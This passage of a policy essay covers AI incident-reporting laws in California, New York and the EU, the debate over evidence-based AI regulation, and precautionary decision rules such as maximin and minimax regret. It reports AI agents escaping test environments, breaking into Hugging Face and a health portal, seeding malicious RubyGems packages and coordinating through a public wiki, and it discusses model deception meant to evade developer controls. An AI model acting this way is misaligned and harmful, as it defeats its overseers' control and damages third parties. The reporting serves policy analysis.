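- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, if it causes death or injury.
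- Loss of control over a model, again if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, at SB 53's usual thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion.
- Deception by a model to evade its developer's controls, if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Normally every three months, large developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Failing to report an incident can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

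KPMG compares the law with those of New York and Illinois, which define an incident in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. At the signing, Hochul's office gave the deadline as 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers that state's law, SB 315.

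The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
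|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | OES | 15 days |
| California's SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement or a public safety agency | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | European Commission's AI Office | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
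| EU code, death | AI Office | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm | AI Office | 15 days |

An evaluator applying the test from the invented example has to name a decision that each report could change. A report of imminent danger in California could change how the police or emergency services respond. Other reports mainly inform future laws, because OES has no power to order a developer to shut down a model. It sends a yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor, who would need months to act on it. According to LawAI, a developer has to give OES only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. OES cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

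The Commission has more decisions to make. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. Under the code, developers should also send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. An equally accurate report could therefore be worth considerably more to the Commission than to California's government.

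### What companies have reported so far

The known reports went to the European Commission in Brussels. On July 23, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a Commission spokesman confirmed that the company had notified it, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a second report, this one about agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. From May 11 to July 2, they had used DseWiki, a German website for developers, as a notice board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether the Commission first heard of the problem from OpenAI or from the researchers.

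In a third incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords or other credentials. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch (2026) adds in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

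OpenAI therefore reported between half and three-quarters of these four incidents. That fraction is not directly comparable to the 70 percent in the invented example, because a single report may reveal a hazard that several incidents share. But outsiders already know about these four, and a company has less reason to report an incident that nobody else has noticed.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. Herbosch explains that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, and that "serious harm to property" seems to mean harm to physical objects. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. The act may also not cover models that a company uses only internally. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and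 OpenAI released it while the incident was under way.

The reports have mostly led to requests for more information. On September 1 the Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers. In October its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty. By then the Commission had not announced a restriction on any model, though the inquiries could still change a later decision.

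Much less is known about California. OES does not have to publish its first yearly anonymized report until January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips, and the individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told company lawyers to use the contact details on the OES website because the office had not yet released an official reporting system.

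Even so, the incidents of 2026 seem to have changed policy in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for regulation based on empirical evidence. In November 2026, his administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

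This is a good example of information changing a government's position, though the Legislature has not enacted the recommendations and politics surely contributed. But it is weak evidence for the value of SB 53's reports. The public learned of the incidents mainly from voluntary disclosures and outside researchers, and LawAI thinks the law will often not cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and attacks another company.

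### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom's veto was part of a wider debate about what governments should know before they regulate AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. It proposes four steps: classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each one, classify the possible policies, and plan which policies would suit which circumstances. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand how AI's risks differ from those of other software.

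In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence, because companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed this but never published an account of the technical and management decisions that led to the problem.

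Casper and colleagues also argue that the published evidence is skewed. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. Companies fund or employ many AI researchers, and an analysis of 100 influential papers found that they emphasized performance far more than users' rights or ethics. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by asking for more research.

These arguments vary in strength. A call for more evidence can be right even if tobacco companies once made a similar one. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 authors of the 2024 article had undisclosed ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. The argument about selective disclosure is stronger, and the RubyGems incident supports it.

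The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and his co-authors apply their high standard only to highly committal policies, and they too call for incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in that reporting, but they also say that the first goal of regulation should be to help people identify and study risks.

The invented example shows why it can make sense to require less evidence for mandatory reporting than for the stricter rule. The government should adopt the stricter rule only if it thinks a high hazard is at least 16 percent likely, but reports have some value at any starting probability from about 2.7 to 36 percent. Someone who puts the probability at 5 percent should therefore oppose the stricter rule and support mandatory reporting, provided that reporting is cheap and the government would act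 on an alarm. Above 36 percent, the government should adopt the stricter rule without waiting for reports.

California followed roughly this approach. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Bommasani was one of its lead writers, and its contributors included Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, two of the five researchers whose company ties Casper and colleagues had criticized. The report draws on historical analysis, modeling and simulations as well as empirical research. This breadth matters for catastrophic risk because a government that accepted only observed harm as evidence could not act before the first catastrophe.

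The report also proposed the "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks. SB 53 put a version of it into law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. One of the report's writers has since moved to OES, which receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic, which has to file them. Such moves spread expertise, but they also show how hard it is to find experts with no connection to the industry.

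### The burden on small companies

In *AI Model Facts*, Perault makes a16z's case against many proposed disclosure rules. A large company has lawyers and policy staff to prepare accurate disclosures, while a start-up has to take people off its product. If every state writes its own rules, the start-up may need to prepare several sets of documents. Perault expects this to reduce competition.

This objection has little force against SB 53 in its current form. The law covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Few start-ups can pay for that much computing power. The American Enterprise Institute published Rinehart's high cost estimates for other AI rules, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes mandatory transparency as "the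 right starting point."

The objection would become stronger if the rules covered more developers or models. Newsom's administration has proposed baseline standards for all AI developers. LawAI wants frontier developers to report incidents with any of their general-purpose models, because better methods will soon make smaller models dangerous. In SB 53, the California Legislature anticipates that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Each extension could lead to reports of more high-hazard cases, but it would also cover more companies for which the paperwork is a real burden.

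### Reports that are too vague to use

Perault also thinks that most disclosures would give users little benefit. He would instead require a short fact sheet with items such as a model's release date, the languages it supports, its developer's location and its scores on standard tests. The sheet might help a customer choose a product, but apart from some test scores, nothing in it would help a government judge whether the hazard is high. By the criterion above, it is therefore worth almost nothing for this purpose.

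While SB 53 was before the governor, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called the bill's reporting duties vague and its framework "untethered to measurable standards", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). LawAI agrees that the law is unclear about when a model's deception has "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

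Vague definitions can reduce the value of reports in two ways. Cautious developers may report everything. If that raises the false alarm rate in the invented example from 10 to 30 percent, the value of the reports falls from $2.2 billion to $0.8 billion. Above a rate of about 41 percent, the reports are worth nothing. Other developers may report only what they clearly must. Suppose they detect 80 percent of the high-hazard cases, the law covers 60 percent of those, and they report 80 percent of what it covers. They then report 38 percent of all high-hazard cases, and the reports are worth about $0.9 billion.

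LawAI's remedy is to define incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. It would also let OES compel records and testimony, so that a short report could lead to a full investigation. Brookings describes SB 53's updates, summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop, but they will create that loop only if somebody can ask follow-up questions and act on the answers.

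Reports can at least provide information that tests do not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that models may show unexpected abilities after release, and that people use them in so many settings that audits cannot anticipate every kind of harm.

Precise definitions may also protect a reporting rule in court. American courts generally allow governments to require companies to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Perault cites two cases, *NetChoice v. Bonta* and *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which a federal appeals court blocked California disclosure rules because they would have made companies express opinions on disputed subjects. In *NetChoice*, the court held that the constitution also limits the government's power to require reports that only it sees. SB 53's quarterly summaries may be easier to challenge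 than its incident reports, because a developer's forecast of catastrophic risk looks more like an opinion, while a report that an agent broke into a server is close to a plain fact.

### Trade secrets and security

A detailed report could reveal how a company trains its models, or show criminals how to repeat an attack. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this exemption does not protect them from hackers. That is one reason Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs, ahead of technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence.

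Kolt and colleagues would also let only governments learn how developers train and deploy their models. Governments, outside experts and other developers that contribute their own reports would all receive information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards. This gives companies a reason to take part and keeps the most commercially sensitive details from competitors. But Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a description of a new safety method may also reveal how to build a better model.

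Too much secrecy can also keep warnings from developers. According to LawAI, OES may share incident reports with the Legislature and with federal and state agencies, but not with other developers that have the same weakness. That recreates the situation before the Three Mile Island accident, when Babcock & Wilcox did not pass an engineer's warning on to the plants that needed it. LawAI recommends confidential alerts to exposed developers and anonymized public findings, similar to those in NASA's aviation reporting system.

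There is little evidence about how often reports to regulators leak, so nobody can say how much harm leaks do. Governments also worry about exposing their own sensitive information. While negotiating how to test Anthropic's Mythos model, the Commission wanted to make sure the company did not obtain sensitive information about European infrastructure.

### Less testing inside companies

A company that must report what it finds has a reason to look less carefully. LawAI sees this problem in SB 53's quarterly summaries, which cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out. A developer can therefore limit what OES learns by assessing its internal risks less thoroughly.

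This may be the most serious objection, because developers could respond badly enough to leave everyone worse informed than before. In the invented example, if developers test less and the reports catch 40 percent of high-hazard cases instead of 70 percent, the reports' value falls from $2.2 billion to about $1 billion. Below about 17 percent, the reports are worth nothing. Developers would also miss problems they would otherwise have found and fixed, a loss the example does not include. Anthropic discovered its three breaches because it chose to search its own records, and a rule that punished such discoveries would discourage further searches.

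One reply is to require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. LawAI proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. OpenAI itself has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attacks on other organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. But as with other requirements, developers can comply with a monitoring rule without improving safety much.

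Another option is to make honest reporting safer for companies. The Commission already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests also waiving some penalties for companies that report, as American aviation regulators do for pilots. But an AI company has more at stake than a pilot. A report can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, and a regulator can waive only its own penalties.

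Both the objection and the replies rest on reasoning about incentives, not on measurements of what AI developers do. An evaluator could start measuring this by recording how many tests each developer runs per model, and what share of the results its staff review, before and after a reporting rule takes effect. A sharp fall would suggest the rule is discouraging tests. The regulator would have to collect these numbers for every model, including those with no incidents to report, because a developer that has stopped looking for incidents will find few.

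## Deciding when no probability can be defended

The calculations about waiting and reporting both began with a probability that AI is dangerous. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on such a probability, or cannot even list the possible outcomes. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) notes that decision science has no agreed method for analyzing uncertain catastrophes. The best-known proposal is the precautionary principle, whose versions permit or require protection before anyone has proven harm.

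### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, opponents of the invented $5 billion rule cannot defeat it just by pointing out that nobody knows p. But this doesn't automatically justify the rule, because a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and the declaration does not specify that level.

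A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. The UN's World Charter for Nature (1982) states that activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* defends this version for AI because developers hold much of the information about the danger. Its effect depends on the standard of proof. A developer that had to show from the accident record alone that the yearly risk was below 0.5 percent would need about 600 years without an accident, which amounts to a ban. If the developer only had to pass tests it already runs, the rule would change little.

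In the version that philosophers discuss most, called maximin, the government compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports that critics find the principle too vague to guide decisions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that it makes little sense even to rank precautionary principles from weak to strong. These three versions can lead to different decisions about the same proposal, so anyone who invokes the principle should say which version they mean.

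### Whether international law already requires a rule

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* treats precaution as a general principle of international law that now applies beyond the environment. It connects this principle to the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats. The UN Human Rights Committee stated in 2019 that a state can violate this duty even if the threat never kills anyone. The Committee also endorsed a precautionary approach, though in a passage about the environment. The paper concludes that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

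It is disputed whether precaution is a principle of general international law. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as one. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that a precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof under a river treaty. Support has grown since then, and in 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

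Even if the duty exists, it binds states rather than AI companies, and states have considerable freedom in how they fulfill it. The paper leaves the form of regulation to later work. A government could therefore accept the whole argument without learning whether the $5 billion rule is better than a cheaper one.

### Three decision rules and one table

In a separate invented example, a government can allow a powerful AI system, restrict it with safeguards or ban it. The table shows the gain or loss in trillions of dollars.

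| Choice | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | +5 | −10 |
| Restrict | +3 | −4 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

Calculating expected value requires a probability. If the chance of danger is 10 percent, allowing the system is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, restricting it is worth 2.3 and banning it is worth 0, so the government should allow it. Restricting is the best choice when the chance of danger is between 25 and 43 percent, and banning is best above 43 percent.

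Maximin requires no probability. The worst outcomes are −10, −4 and 0, so the government should ban the system.

Minimax regret doesn't require a probability either. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best result the government could have had in the same scenario. If the AI is safe, a ban has a regret of 5, because allowing the system would have gained 5. If it is dangerous, allowing it has a regret of 10. The government chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is restriction, with a largest regret of 4.

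One more scenario is a severe pandemic in which only an unrestricted AI system can design a vaccine in time. The loss is 1 if the government allowed the system, 12 if it restricted the system and 15 if it banned it.

| Decision rule | Choice with two scenarios | Choice with the pandemic added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 10% chance of danger and 1% of the pandemic | Allow | Allow |
| Expected value, 30% chance of danger and 1% of the pandemic | Restrict | Restrict |
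| Maximin | Ban | Allow |
| Minimax regret | Restrict | Allow |

Maximin now leads to no restrictions instead of a ban. Neither maximin nor minimax regret uses the pandemic's probability, so whoever lists the scenarios can decide the result. Under expected value, with a 30 percent chance of danger, the pandemic would change the choice only if its probability were above about 4.4 percent.

Treating all scenarios as equally likely does not avoid this problem. With the original two scenarios, the chance of danger is a half, which favors a ban. Splitting the safe scenario into one with fast growth and one with slow growth, with the same payoffs, lowers the chance of danger to a third, which favors restriction instead.

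Maximin rejects the $5 billion rule because the rule makes a catastrophe less likely but no smaller. The worst case is a loss of $10 trillion without the rule and $10 trillion plus $5 billion with it. Maximin would reject the rule even if it removed 99 percent of the risk. Worst-case reasoning supports measures that rule out a disaster or limit its size, but many AI rules aim to make one less likely.

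Some forms of caution take account of a lower probability. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if unknown probabilities were unfavorable, while risk avoidance gives bad outcomes extra weight even when people know the probabilities. Buchak considers risk avoidance the better foundation for precaution. A simple way to apply it is to square the probability of the better outcome. In the two-scenario table, restriction then becomes best at a 13 percent chance of danger instead of 25, and a ban at 24 percent instead of 43. A risk-avoidant government could support the $5 billion rule at a lower p than the usual threshold, but it would still need some estimate of p.

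### When worst-case reasoning is defensible

Few defenders of maximin would use it everywhere. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) says the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but attractive under certain conditions. *A Core Precautionary Principle* (Gardiner 2006) takes three conditions for using it from John Rawls's theory of justice: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about the gains they would give up, and the rejected options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

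Sunstein builds on this in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, where he argues that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' gains do not differ hugely, and choosing maximin does not cause extremely significant losses. Regulators can often judge whether these conditions hold without knowing probabilities, because they only have to compare the sizes of outcomes.

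| Condition | Reporting and audits for frontier developers | A ban on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probability | Mostly met for a global catastrophe, although some people would defend a range | The same |
| Small loss of gains | Probably met if delays are short | Not met if AI would bring large medical and economic gains |
| Unacceptable outcome without the rule | Met for extinction, but not for the smallest incidents under SB 53 | Met for extinction |
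| Realistic threat | Partly met, because AI agents have completed early stages of one path but not the later ones | The same |
| Much better worst case with the rule | Not met, because a catastrophe remains possible | Met only if the ban holds worldwide and causes no comparable disaster |

Rules that cost little tend not to meet the last condition, and a ban does not meet the condition about gains. A requirement that developers be able to reliably contain a model and shut it down might come closest to meeting all five, if it worked and did not cost much.

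Past uses of these conditions are a reason for caution. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops met them, but Sunstein says this example now looks badly out of date.

Some economists deny that there are decisions without probabilities. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but that this does not make those probabilities a sound basis for action. This is a good answer to Friedman, but a government still has to choose, and its choice will favor some probabilities over others.

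A more practical objection, which Sunstein largely accepts, is that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often defend a range of probabilities, such as 1 to 5 percent. If the whole range is on one side of the break-even threshold, they don't need maximin.

Maximin also works poorly for a society that faces many threats. Suppose 20 hazards might be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities, and another 20 would be very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90 percent. Sunstein points out that a society could spend everything it has on eliminating one of the first 20 and have nothing left for hazards that are almost certain to occur.

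### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected value can also break down because the calculation has no finite answer. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how this could happen:

1. Suppose that future consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation (a measure of its spread). Extreme falls are then so rare that they barely affect the average.
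2. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from limited data that contain few extreme events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 99 percent chance that the standard deviation is 1 and a 1 percent chance that it is 3. The probability of a fall of more than 6 rises from about 1 in a billion to about 1 in 4,400, almost entirely because of the unlikely larger spread.
3. Weitzman averages over all possible spreads with Bayes' rule and a prior that excludes none of them. The result is a Student's t distribution, whose tail is a heavy power law. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law with any finite amount of data.
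4. In a standard economic model, an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. At a common level of risk aversion, it is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth.
5. Further along the tail, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially while its probability shrinks only as a power. The product eventually grows, and the total is infinite.

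Strictly, the infinite quantity is the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption, not a loss in dollars. Taken literally, it means people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little consumption in the future. Weitzman avoids this conclusion by adding a finite value for civilization, similar to the value of a statistical life. The best policy then depends heavily on that value, which he presumes is very big. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details.

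Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that a fat tail alone does not produce the result. In his simplified version, the probability density of a consumption level c near zero is proportional to c^k, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−α), where α measures risk aversion. Their product is proportional to c^(k − α), and its total over consumption levels near zero is finite as long as α is less than k + 1.

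Nordhaus estimated the exponent, k, from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With k at 3, the theorem requires α to be at least 4, which he considers a higher level of risk aversion than people normally have. But for falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate of k is about 2.4, so an α of 3.4 would be enough. His estimates also seem to describe cumulative probabilities rather than densities. If so, both thresholds for α would be lower by 1.

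His objection to the infinite value of a dollar near zero consumption is stronger. An infinite value implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Robert Pindyck makes a similar reply in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even when the distribution has a fat tail. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

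Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's theorem does not include policy. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies. For example, if an AI rule covers only American developers, a catastrophe that would start abroad with or without the rule is not a reason to adopt it.

Other parts of Nordhaus's reply don't carry over to AI. He uses ice core data to put an upper limit on how much the climate could warm, but AI researchers have no comparable record. He himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the extreme events that deserve careful attention.

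He suggests a useful way to check whether the best policy stops changing as the analyst includes rarer and rarer disasters. Suppose that a disaster ten times as large is 20 times as rare. Each step then adds half as much expected loss as the one before, and the total settles at twice the first step. If the larger disaster is only five times as rare, each step adds twice as much as the one before, and the answer depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. For AI, the dismal theorem therefore mostly raises the same problem of choosing L.

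### Harm that spreads through a whole system

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and four co-authors reserve strong precaution for harm that can spread through a connected system and cause irreversible ruin, and accept ordinary risk management for local harm. In their view, genetically modified crops call for strong precaution because any harm from them could spread through ecosystems, but small-scale nuclear power does not.

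Their main argument concerns repeated risks. Suppose a society accepts one new technology after another, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin. It has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 such decisions and a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 5,000. Each risk may look acceptable by itself, but a society that no longer exists cannot benefit from later gains.

The argument fits some AI dangers better than others. An agent that breaks into one company causes local harm, but a model that helps terrorists start a pandemic or copies itself across many networks could cause systemic harm. When many organizations use the same model, they also share its weaknesses.

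However, the calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If each technology taught people enough to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of ruin would stay below 0.2 percent. Taleb and his co-authors would reply that people shouldn't count on learning if the first failure could be ruinous. But their argument doesn't show which technologies pose a risk of ruin, and their confidence about genetically modified crops looks less justified now than when they wrote.

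### Precaution against the rule itself

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected that the strong precautionary principle is "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". AI could cause a catastrophe, so the principle forbids a government to allow it. But a ban could leave the world without an AI that would have stopped a pandemic, or give the lead to a less careful country, so the principle forbids a ban too. Restrictions short of a ban carry some of both risks, so it also forbids those.

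This objection is decisive against anyone who applies precaution only to the technology. The rule's own risks need the same scrutiny and standard of evidence. Examining them can also improve the rule. If the restrictions in the invented example included an emergency exemption that reduced the loss in the pandemic from 12 to 3, maximin and minimax regret would both favor restriction, even with the pandemic on the list.

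Sunstein supports some precaution. In the same book, he proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probabilities are unknown, and he wants regulators to reduce those risks in the least costly way. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### Safety through trial and error

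The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A regulator that permits only what developers have already proven safe also blocks discoveries that would reduce other dangers. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) applied similar reasoning to digital technology, arguing that innovators should generally not need permission and that policies based on hypothetical worst cases prevent the best outcomes.

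Wildavsky's argument applies especially well to deep uncertainty. People who cannot predict the next danger will probably spend their money guarding against the wrong one. He therefore preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens.

The history of nuclear power partly supports him, since American regulators ordered many improvements after Three Mile Island. But people survived that accident to learn from it and could see what had gone wrong. Trial and error suits AI-assisted fraud, faulty software and most other everyday harms from AI for the same reasons, but not an error that destroys people's ability to correct it. Contained tests can make errors smaller, but OpenAI's agents escaped from the tests meant to contain them.

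Governments can still use Wildavsky's point about resilience. Vaccine factories and sturdier power grids would reduce the loss from several kinds of disaster, whether or not AI caused them, and would not slow AI development. Under maximin they also have an advantage over the $5 billion rule, because they make the worst case less severe.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom described in 2009, an unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous magical reward. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value.

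An argument for AI regulation has the same weakness if it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If someone sets L at $10^30 to represent all future generations, a $5 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 200 billion billion, a reduction nobody could ever check. An opponent could reply with an equally fanciful argument that the rule itself would cause extinction.

Under Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic, a government can ignore a threat unless somebody describes how it would happen and provides evidence for at least some of the steps. The mugger has no such evidence, but there is some for AI risk, because AI agents have broken into real companies. A drawback of the requirement is that ignored risks can add up. If a government ignored 100 separate threats because each had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, it would be ignoring a combined risk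 of about 1 percent.

Pascal's mugging is a weaker objection to the invented rule, which needs to lower the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000, because people insure their houses against risks of that size. The estimates behind such a figure may be unreliable, but that is a different objection from saying the probability is too small to matter.

### Tests for a precautionary case

Anyone who defends an AI rule on precautionary grounds should be able to answer these questions:

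- How would the catastrophe happen, and has any part of that path already occurred? A bare statement that AI might do something terrible is not enough.
- Can anyone defend a range for the probability? If so, the government should compare it with the break-even threshold before turning to worst-case reasoning.
- Does the rule rule out the worst outcome, make it smaller or only make it less likely? If it only makes a disaster less likely, maximin cannot support it, and its defenders need expected value or risk avoidance.
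- What is the worst realistic result of the rule itself? Supporters of a pause should consider a lost medical breakthrough and a less careful rival as seriously as they consider a loss of control over AI.
- Could people survive the error and correct it? If they could, trial and error may provide more safety at a lower cost.
- Would a cheaper measure protect people equally well? Even the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures.
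- Does the recommendation survive one more plausible scenario, or an estimate of L that is ten times lower? If not, the case depends on whoever chose the scenarios and the loss.
- What evidence would lead the government to relax the rule? World Trade Organization rules on food safety let governments act on insufficient evidence, but only provisionally. An AI rule that rests on ignorance should likewise have a date on which the government reviews what it has learned.
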